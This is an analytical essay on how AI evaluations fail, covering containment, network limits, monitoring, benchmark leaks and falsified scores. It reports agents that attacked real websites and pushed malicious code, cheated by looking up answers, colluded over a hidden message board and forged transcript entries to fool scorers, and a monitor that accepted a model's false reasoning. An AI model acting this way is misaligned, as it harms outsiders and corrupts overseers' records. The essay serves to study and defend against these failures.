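In a related experiment on the PyPI incident, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence the model saw. With clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is slightly at odds with AISI's result, though the two teams studied different incidents, and a statement in a prompt about a target may be easier to dismiss than direct evidence.

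Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs the model had received during the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The outputs had therefore been clear enough to recognize the system as real, but something about being in the middle of the task had led the model to the more convenient conclusion that it wasn't.

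Permission seems to have affected Opus 4.7 more, as it had already recognised that its target was real. It went ahead with the attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model had stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which looked encouraging in July, but it carried on attacking in most of the reruns.

There is some evidence that newer Claude models behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

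AISI likewise found that newer Claude models attacked less, but those models also remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In September, however, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

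### Operational failure or misbehaving model

In July Anthropic described the Irregular incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models had been wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and that they had used an open path rather than breaking out of the test environment. It also said that the models had stuck to the assigned task throughout and that the newest had stopped on its own.

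Anthropic has since changed its mind and now finds that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever reading of the evidence let the task continue, and that the models were reckless about harm. It regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It still thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

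Irregular's view is closer to Anthropic's original one. It argues that most frontier models would have found the real website easy to exploit, so the name-clash incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. This argument is reasonable for the models' ability but weaker for their behaviour, because Gemini stopped after recognising a real company and Opus 4.7 didn't.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, places three of the early incidents, including AISI's, at level 2 of its scale for loss of control over AI. Willison is not surprised that models with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets.

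AISI's figures provide a rough check, because all seven models had internet access and no cyber classifiers. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. At Mythos 5's rate, the other six models would have gone out of bounds in about 16 or 17 of their 79 runs, instead of one.

The network alone therefore doesn't explain what happened. The comparison is crude, though, because the runs weren't independent. Some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. A less capable model may also stay within bounds because it never identifies a way out.

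An open network and a model that would misuse it were both necessary, so the two explanations conflict only if the aim is to assign blame. An evaluator can control the network but can't retrain a developer's model, and often tests the model because nobody yet knows how it will behave. AISI likewise says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

### How much realism a test needs

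Irregular, like AISI, defends internet access in tests because real attackers have it, and argues that some scenarios serve no purpose without it. A test without internet access might mislead a developer into releasing a model with safeguards that are too weak, which could do far more harm than a test that accidentally reaches real systems.

Open access can also spoil the measurement. AISI wanted to know whether agents could get through its practice networks. An agent that spends a day and a half pressing a stranger to accept malicious code gives alarming evidence about its behaviour, but little about whether it can get through those networks. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions weren't needed to complete the task either.

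Evaluators can keep much of the realism without giving agents full internet access. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools. An evaluator could instead keep copies of common tools on a local server, or allow downloads only from a short list of addresses. This would be safer than open access but not completely safe, since OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face by exploiting this kind of software download service.

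Realistic company names are even easier to do without. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, such as ".test" and ".example", that nobody can register, so a fictional company with one of these addresses can never clash with a real website. Such an address would make it more obvious to the model that it was in a test, so an evaluator that wants to study behaviour as well as ability may prefer an ordinary name. The evaluator would then have to make sure the name led only to its own machines.

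Some tests will still need a live connection, for example to find out whether an agent can gather useful information about a real organisation. In those cases, the evaluator has to decide what it would learn from the connection and which of the agent's actions it could stop.

### Network limits

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. In August it promised to require staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. On 1 October it announced that it had tightened its network controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its testing.

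Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models too. It has resumed them under rules it published on 31 August for partners who test such models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox can connect only to the model's own API, and the evaluator keeps the API keys outside the sandbox. The evaluator checks this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope.

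The partner must also have the model under test try to escape from the sandbox, with close human supervision, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic would like partners to do this at length before the evaluation starts, which will be hard to fit into current schedules. Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations, and evaluators can't run this check until they have the new model. Developers that want the check will have to provide the model earlier or accept results later.

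Irregular plans to document each test's set-up with the customer, which addresses the mismatch between Anthropic's prompts and Irregular's network. It also wants to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching website after the designers choose the name. It has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and is preparing a white paper on wider standards, including when to allow internet access.

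### Live monitoring

Irregular says existing live monitoring tools flag most of what the model is supposed to be doing, a problem that also arises when watching for a dishonest insider. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one real incident in 10,000 runs, and that a monitor catches every real incident but wrongly flags 1 run in 100. Staff would have to look through about 100 false alarms to find the real incident, and may well start ignoring the alarms before they find it.

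Network limits make monitoring much easier. If a sandbox should connect only to the model's API, any attempt to reach another address is a warning, and nobody has to judge whether the attack behind it is legitimate. If the sandbox has open internet access, the monitor needs information about which targets are in scope and has to work out what the agent is doing. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and to have it alert a human and end the run when the model goes outside that scope.

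A monitor that relies on the model's own explanation can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have caught the other incidents but missed the PyPI one. In that incident, Mythos 5 had argued that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this argument. Anthropic says its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch all of these behaviours. It seems sensible for them to give more weight to a model's actions on the network than to its explanation of them.

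### Solvable tasks and clear instructions

AISI has promised extra checks that each task can be solved by its intended route, and Anthropic now requires partners to confirm this in advance. When a target is offline or a task is broken, an agent often looks for another route, which could harm outsiders. The checks also make scores more reliable, since failing an impossible task is little evidence of a lack of ability.

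An unsolvable task can still be useful if the evaluator chooses it deliberately. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model gives up or breaks the rules. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cyber exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and contained conflicting clues about whether it was real.

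Anthropic also asks partners to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions rather than descriptions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas the description "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model may then explain away evidence that it is online. There is some reason to expect this to help, because Opus 4.7 was more cautious when it had signs that an attack was unauthorised.

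Prompt instructions alone won't be enough to keep agents within a test's limits. AISI's prompt had named several systems as out of bounds, but some agents still targeted outside parties it hadn't mentioned. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tested.

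Most of these fixes concern tests of hacking ability, but agents can cause similar problems in other tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving the company Trajectory Labs, which was running an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model behaves rather than how well it can hack. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. Anthropic's rules for partners apply in full only to cyber-related evaluations, so an evaluator could follow them fully and still run a test like this one with an open connection.

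## How private test questions and answers leak

An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during a test. The test questions may already be in the model's training data, too. Evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether either kind of contamination has occurred.

### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions on a 300-question test. Then 60 of the questions (20%) leak, and the model gets all of those right. It still gets 40% of the other 240 right, which is 96 questions. Its total is 156 out of 300, or 52%.

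The leak adds 12 percentage points to the score, more than four times the typical sampling error. A different set of 300 equally hard questions would give a slightly different score by chance, and for a true score of 40% the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 300), or about 2.8 points. Published error bars normally cover only sampling error, so a reader couldn't detect the leak from them or by running the same test again.

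More generally, if a fraction L of the questions leaks and the model would otherwise get a fraction p right, the leak adds L × (1 − p) to the score, so weak models gain the most. A 20% leak adds 18 points to a true score of 10%, but only 2 points to a true score of 90%. For the model in the example, a leak of 14 questions adds as much as the standard error.

These figures are for a model that gets every leaked question right, which is realistic if it copies from an answer key during the test. Models remember their training data less reliably. If the model in the example got only 70% of the leaked questions right, the leak would add 6 points.

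### Publication on the web

Developers train their models largely on text that automated programs have copied from the web. Once an author publishes a test, copies can spread to other sites, and taking down the original doesn't remove them. Many authors publish anyway so that other researchers can check the questions and run the test themselves.

Some tests use material that was public from the start. Cybench uses capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions for humans. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that competitors or organisers later posted solutions to many of these challenges. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix old bugs in open-source software, and newer versions of the same software contain the fixes.

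An author can also write a new question without knowing that much of the answer is already online. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a mathematics problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model seems to have found a 2011 draft paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. I wouldn't call this cheating, since searching the literature is a normal part of research, but the problem no longer measured quite what its author intended.

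### Questions sent to the developer

Questions sent through an API reach the developer's servers, but the evaluator can keep the answers private. In FrontierMath, the benchmark that problem came from, the model submits its answer, and the evaluator can use a program to compare it with the key.

A developer that has only the questions can still try to work out the answers by paying experts, or by running a strong model on each question many times and taking the most common answer. This gets easier as models improve, so keeping only the answers secret becomes less effective at protecting a test.

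It is hard to say how often developers take test questions from their logs, if they do it at all. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that the odds were 2 to 1 or better against OpenAI doing so, citing bad publicity, staff discomfort, the risk of whistleblowers and internal privacy rules. That guess covers only deliberate copying. A developer that trains on customers' conversations could also pick up test questions by accident.

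This kind of leak is impossible if the evaluator runs the model on its own machines. Evaluators can do that with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but most of the strongest models are not open-weight.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

A developer may also get the questions because it paid for them. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of problems that mathematicians had written for the benchmark and that Epoch would mostly keep unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

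On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper for its support in creating the benchmark. None of the four previous versions had mentioned OpenAI.

In the LessWrong post, a contractor who had worked on the problems complained that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians who was paying, although it had set strict secrecy rules for them. They had signed confidentiality agreements and could not email about the problems or put them into online tools such as Overleaf and Colab. These precautions were sensible, because there were more than 60 contributors, according to a commenter, and any of them could have leaked a problem by pasting it into the wrong website. But many contributors seem to have believed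 that the precautions kept the problems from every AI company, when OpenAI had most of them.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the funding and OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3, and Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one.

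Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was responsible for not telling some of them.

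Besiroglu cited the held-back set as a safeguard before it was complete. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that the team was still developing the set and had not independently verified o3's score, though he personally believed the score was legitimate.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and I know of no evidence that it did. But several commenters pointed out that, even without training on the test, a developer who has all of it can run it on every experimental version of a model and keep whatever works. If the developer tried ten equally good versions on 300 problems and kept the best scorer, luck alone could make that version look about 4 percentage points better than it is, assuming the versions made independent mistakes. The developer would also get quick feedback on its research that its competitors didn't have.

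Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they start work. It has also withheld more from OpenAI in Tier 4, a later set of especially hard problems. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the tier's original 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20. But OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

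*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships. Such a rule would have kept Epoch's contributors from being surprised by OpenAI's funding, but Epoch would still have needed a different contract or sponsor to make the test equally fair to OpenAI's competitors.

### Answers within reach during the test

A test that is absent from a model's training data can still leak while the model is taking it. CAISI calls this solution contamination. In November 2025, it described using an AI tool to search its old transcripts for examples and having people check each success the tool found.

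On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding a walkthrough or the flag online, and one in which o3 did so. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the software in two of 498 tasks, which would have raised its score by at most 0.4 points. CAISI had also accidentally left the answer to one Cybench challenge in a configuration file, where agents found it. These numbers are small, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

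In August 2026, the US startup Frontier Security reported a more blatant example. It had been testing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking challenges in a sandbox built with AISI's Inspect software. The sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed a few sites that supply software packages, including GitHub, which hosted the test's official files. According to Frontier's account, quoted by Paganini (2026) in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, Kimi found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the files and read the solution instead of solving the challenge.

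Early news reports, including one in The Standard, said that Kimi had escaped its test environment. Frontier clarified on 8 August that the sandbox had not given the model unrestricted internet access. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* concludes that the case was a failure of test integrity, not an escape. This seems right, because Kimi used a connection that the sandbox allowed and didn't break into anything. By contrast, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and stole answers to the hacking test ExploitGym.

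The two organisations disagreed about who was at fault. In a statement to *WIRED*, AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible", according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). It said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect and that AISI publishes detailed guidance on how to do so. Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access. Moonshot declined to comment to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily, 2026).

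AISI has the better argument about the sandbox, because Frontier ran the test and could have checked which sites the model could reach. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the sandbox had leaked but said the episode also suggested that Kimi lacked internal guardrails. Looking up answers counts against Kimi, but CAISI had already caught two OpenAI models doing it, so the behaviour is not unique to Moonshot's model.

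AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the testing software for the answer. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

These are attempts of every kind, and many failed. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, and believes no successful cheating has affected its published results. Without such checks, if a model cheated successfully in 14% of runs and would otherwise have solved 40% of those tasks, its score would rise by about 8 points.

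Frontier's sandbox and CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified both allowed some internet access for installing or maintaining software packages. Removing GitHub from the list of permitted sites would have stopped Kimi, but it wouldn't protect a test like SWE-bench Verified, because an agent can also download the corrected code from a package registry. For that kind of test, the evaluator needs a local copy of the packages from before the fix.

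### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

If a model has trained on a test, it should do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. Comparing the two scores is probably the most useful check for contaminated training data, because it works without access to the data or the model's internals. But it needs a lot of new questions.

In the example at the start, the model scored 52% on the leaked test and would score about 40% on fresh questions. With 300 fresh questions, an evaluator would have about an 84% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 50, the chance falls to about 36%, so the evaluator would usually miss the leak.

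FrontierMath's held-back sets are about this small. Epoch's results for GPT-5.4 Pro, which it tested before release, show how little they can settle.

| Private problems | What OpenAI had been given | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, 237 problems | Questions and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, 53 problems | Questions only | 42% |
| Tier 4, 28 problems | Questions and solutions | 25% |
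| Tier 4, 20 problems | Neither | 55% |

Epoch found that neither difference was statistically significant. For Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +25 points, so the result is consistent with either no leak or a fairly large one.

The scores rule out the possibility that GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised all 237 solutions, because it would then have scored close to 100% on those problems. In Tier 4, both GPT-5.4 Pro and an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, did better on the problems that Epoch had held back. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 held back. I think these results are moderately good evidence against a large leak.

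The held-back problems may also be easier or harder than the others. Epoch could check this by testing models from companies that have neither set. If Anthropic's and Google's models also scored 10 points lower on the held-back problems in Tiers 1–3, those problems would just be harder. If only OpenAI's models did, that would be much more suspicious.

### Marker strings, question order and wrong answers

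Some test authors put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a test. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file or on something that quotes the string.

A model's failure to complete the marker string is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the questions. Somebody may have copied the questions to another site without the string, or the model may have learned the answers but not the string. A developer that wanted to cheat could also delete the string from its training data and keep the questions.

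Another check uses the order of the questions, since a model that has never seen a test should have no tendency to assign a higher probability to the published order. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in the published order and in, say, 99 random shuffles. If the model has never seen the test, there is only a 1% chance that the published order will be more probable than all 99 shuffles.

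This test gives an exact probability of a false alarm, but it catches only some leaks. It requires log-probabilities, which a black-box evaluator doesn't get. It also works only if the model saw many of the questions together in their original order. A developer that collected questions one at a time from its API logs, or shuffled or reworded them before training, would probably go undetected.

Mistakes in the answer key can also help detect leaks. A model that solves a problem correctly will usually give a different answer from a wrong key. If a model repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers, and they aren't mistakes a solver would naturally make, the key has probably leaked. An evaluator could plant a few wrong answers in the key for this purpose and leave those questions out of the score.

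None of these checks is designed to catch a model that looks up the answer during the test. To catch that, a person or a program has to read the transcripts. Asking the model doesn't work well. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to their attempts, described them as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention them in their reasoning.

### No-retention agreements

A developer's promise not to log the test traffic protects well against accidents, since logs that were never kept can't end up in training data. It protects less well against a dishonest developer, because the evaluator can't see what happens on the developer's servers. The evaluator might learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or an implausibly good score.

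A no-retention agreement also covers only what passes through the API. It would have made little difference to most of FrontierMath, because OpenAI already had the problems under its contract with Epoch.

Commenters on LessWrong urged Epoch to get OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems in writing. One of the contributors doubted that a written promise would reassure them much, since compliance would be hard to check and people often don't notice what they are training on. Another commenter replied that breaking a written promise would carry a bigger legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. Both points are right, and an evaluator should ask for a written promise because it places little burden on an honest developer. The promise should rule out both training on the test and using it to guide development.

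### Rotating and holding back questions

An evaluator can also replace questions regularly, on the assumption that they will leak. This limits how long a leak can distort scores and provides the fresh questions needed to detect leaks.

The cost seems manageable for tests like FrontierMath. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. That is $400 to $2,000 per problem, so replacing 60 would cost $24,000 to $120,000. The estimate is very rough, and building a realistic practice network probably costs far more than writing a mathematics problem.

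Rotating test questions also makes it harder to compare models over time. If a new model scores 5 points higher than last year's on a partly new test, the new questions may just be easier. To check this, the evaluator can rerun the old model on the new questions if the developer still offers it.

In capture-the-flag exercises, the evaluator can generate a new random flag for every run, so a flag that the model has memorised or found online is useless. The model can still use a published walkthrough, but it has to carry out the steps itself.

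Held-back questions are most useful when the developer has neither the questions nor the answers, as in part of Tier 4. Even these become less secret the first time the evaluator sends them to the developer's API. An evaluator could save some questions for occasional use, such as when a model's score rises suspiciously fast. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file so that it can later prove it hasn't changed the questions, though this wouldn't show who had read them.

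### What secrecy costs

Fewer people can find the mistakes in a secret test. In an earlier analysis of FrontierMath, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. If a third of the problems really had fatal errors, a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 67%. That would distort the score more than the 20% leak in the example, though in the opposite direction.

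Secrecy was probably only part of the reason, because the problems are so hard that few people could have checked them even if Epoch had published them all. But Epoch couldn't show OpenAI's problems to outside experts without permission, and readers who might have spotted a mistake never saw the questions.

Publishing a sample of the problems lets outside experts check for errors. Epoch has made 12 problems public and reports scores on the private ones separately, so a leak of the public problems doesn't affect the main results. At an error rate of 42%, a random sample of 12 would contain about five faulty problems, enough to alert any expert who worked through it. An evaluator can also show the private questions to a few outside reviewers, but each reviewer is another person who could leak them.

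Epoch AI has since tried tests whose answers can't leak because nobody knows them. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a set of unsolved research problems, initially 14, for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work. Epoch charges for access to the checking programs but promises not to give any company exclusive access. Epoch relies on the proof-checking language Lean for another set, based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

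Epoch has to remove a problem from these tests once somebody solves it, because the solution becomes public, and it can include only problems whose solutions a program can check. The approach is also hard to apply to tests of dangerous abilities. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can't publish the questions and wait for solutions, so those tests will continue to depend on secrecy.

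## Falsified scores and test records

Even when the questions stay secret, a score is reliable only if the record of what the model did is accurate and the scorer passes only real solutions. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways to corrupt the records and the scorer, and some added false entries to their own test records.

### From an action to a published number

The harness records each agent action and its result in the transcript. The scorer then grades the final answer, the transcript or both, and the evaluator publishes the pass rate.

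Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 capture-the-flag tasks without cheating. A fault at any stage of the evaluation can change the reported result or hide that it is wrong.

| Stage | Example of a fault | Published score | Would the transcripts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The model looks up ten more flags | 50% | Usually |
| Transcript | The model looks up the same ten flags, but the record shows ten real break-ins | 50% | Perhaps not |
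| Scorer | The scorer wrongly passes a tenth of the 60 failed attempts | 46% | Yes, if somebody marks them again |
| Publication | Somebody enters 60 instead of 40 | 60% | Yes, if somebody recounts the passes |

The false transcripts hide the cheating from anyone who reviews the test later. They don't add any points in this example, because the scorer checks only the flag. If the scorer also checks the transcript to see how the model got the flag, a false record can turn a fail into a pass.

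### Scorers that pass unsolved tasks

A scorer that wrongly passes a fraction f of failed attempts raises a true score of p by f × (1 − p), so the scores of weak models rise the most, as they also do when questions leak.

Some well-known tests of agents have had much worse scorers than the one in the table. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, so an agent passes them by changing nothing. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu, Tengjun Jin and colleagues reported in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that gave only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

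SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test, runs software checks on each fix, and a wrong fix passes if the checks don't cover the mistake. Boxi Yu and colleagues added more checks in *UTBoost*, also from 2025, and found 345 wrong fixes that the original scorer had passed. The corrections affected about 24% of entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

Neither flaw requires a model to cheat. An evaluator can easily catch the τ-bench flaw by running an agent that does nothing and checking which tasks it passes. This won't expose a scorer that only a more active model can fool. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, calls that kind of cheating "grader gaming". CAISI can look for grader gaming with the same AI-assisted transcript review that caught models looking up answers, provided the transcripts are accurate.

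### The July incident at OpenAI

ExploitGym, the test behind the July incident, gives an agent software with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that particular flaw to break in and retrieve a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The company had switched off the cyber classifiers and intended the agents to have no contact with each other or the internet.

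The agents got around both restrictions by misusing an internal service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs had been leaving each other messages there since May, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity then crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

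OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents took private code and test data from the company, including files from CyberGym, a related test.

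Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

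### Why the agents wanted to fool the scorer

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents found a shortcut that gave them the correct flag for any task. They continued the attack because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that taking the shortcut would make them fail a second check, based on their transcripts. Early news reports instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

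The agents attacked another company and falsified records to get past such a check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one. It accepted any correct flag, however the agent got it, so an agent could have submitted its flag on the first day and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive for the attack was to learn how to fool the scorer. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By this classification, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and agents that joined at other times may have had different motives.

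OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it also says that, in many cases, agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The investigators' explanation better accounts for these continued attacks.

The agents' motive affects what an evaluator should protect. If they had only been trying to get answers, better security for the answer key might have been enough. An agent that already has the answer and is trying to make it look legitimate will target the scorer and the records. A scorer that reads transcripts can catch shortcuts, so it is still worth having, but it gives a model that is trying to pass a reason to falsify the transcript.

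### What happened to the ExploitGym scores

ExploitGym estimates that attackers cannot break into 30–40% of its target programs using the intended flaw. This was not deliberate, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether an attacker could use a particular flaw.

OpenAI's figures seem more optimistic than the creators' estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the creators were right, that number should be between about 270 and 360. Their estimate may be too high, or OpenAI's models may have passed about 70 to 160 impossible tasks by other routes, which a scorer that ignores the method would allow. Reading the transcripts of passes on tasks that experts consider impossible would help settle this.

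The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The shortcut would have produced a correct flag for these tasks too. An agent that used it on every task would have scored 100%, compared with 78% for an agent that solved every task any OpenAI model had ever passed.

An evaluator can use this gap as a warning sign by including a few tasks it knows to be impossible. Any pass on one of them means the model cheated or the scorer is faulty. OpenAI's experience suggests doing this only in a well-isolated environment, because impossible tasks also led the agents to look for ways out of their environment.

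The message board also damaged the scores by letting agents work together across runs. Evaluators normally treat each run as a separate attempt, and their error bars depend on this. These agents shared discoveries and handed unfinished work to each other. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might help other agents cheat. An agent could therefore fail because it had sacrificed its own task, or succeed by using the work of hundreds of others, and either result would be weak evidence of what one agent can do alone.

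### False entries in the transcripts

The investigators found false tool records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, about 7%. These records showed a command or a result that didn't match what had happened. In one example, the recorded output could not have come from the command next to it.

All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. No agent seems to have used the technique to fake a whole solution, although several discussed doing so. Agents also tried to edit earlier parts of their transcripts to remove evidence of the shortcut. The investigators saw no sign that this had worked by 13 July, when their review period ended.

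The figure of 96 is probably too low. The investigators used AI to search for false entries, and they know it missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

The 7% also applies only to agents that used the message board, where they could copy the technique. If OpenAI had started 20,000 agents (an invented figure) and no others had falsified anything, the share of all agents would be about 0.5%. So the 7% is a poor estimate of how often models falsify records in ordinary tests. The finding matters because it shows that agents could falsify records in the transcripts that OpenAI gave outside investigators as evidence.

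### OpenAI's account of the records

OpenAI and the investigators both published accounts on 26 August, and the two differ on which records the falsification affected. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them.

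Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log, but the investigators guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript they had. OpenAI may also have been thinking mainly of attempts to change older entries, in which case the two sides agree. Or OpenAI's statement may be true only because the grader checked just the flag and the monitors were not running.

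The investigators' account is stronger on this point because it gives a count and describes the entries, while OpenAI does neither and doesn't say which logs it means. OpenAI had also reviewed the investigators' drafts, so it could have explained the difference.

The two sides agree that the agents were mostly trying to deceive automated scorers rather than people. This is only slightly reassuring, because a false record can mislead anyone who reads it, even if the agent did not intend that.

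### How far the investigators' evidence goes

OpenAI planned for the three investigators to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra visits changed the findings considerably.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the selection was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI later found transcripts for six. A larger check by OpenAI indicated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

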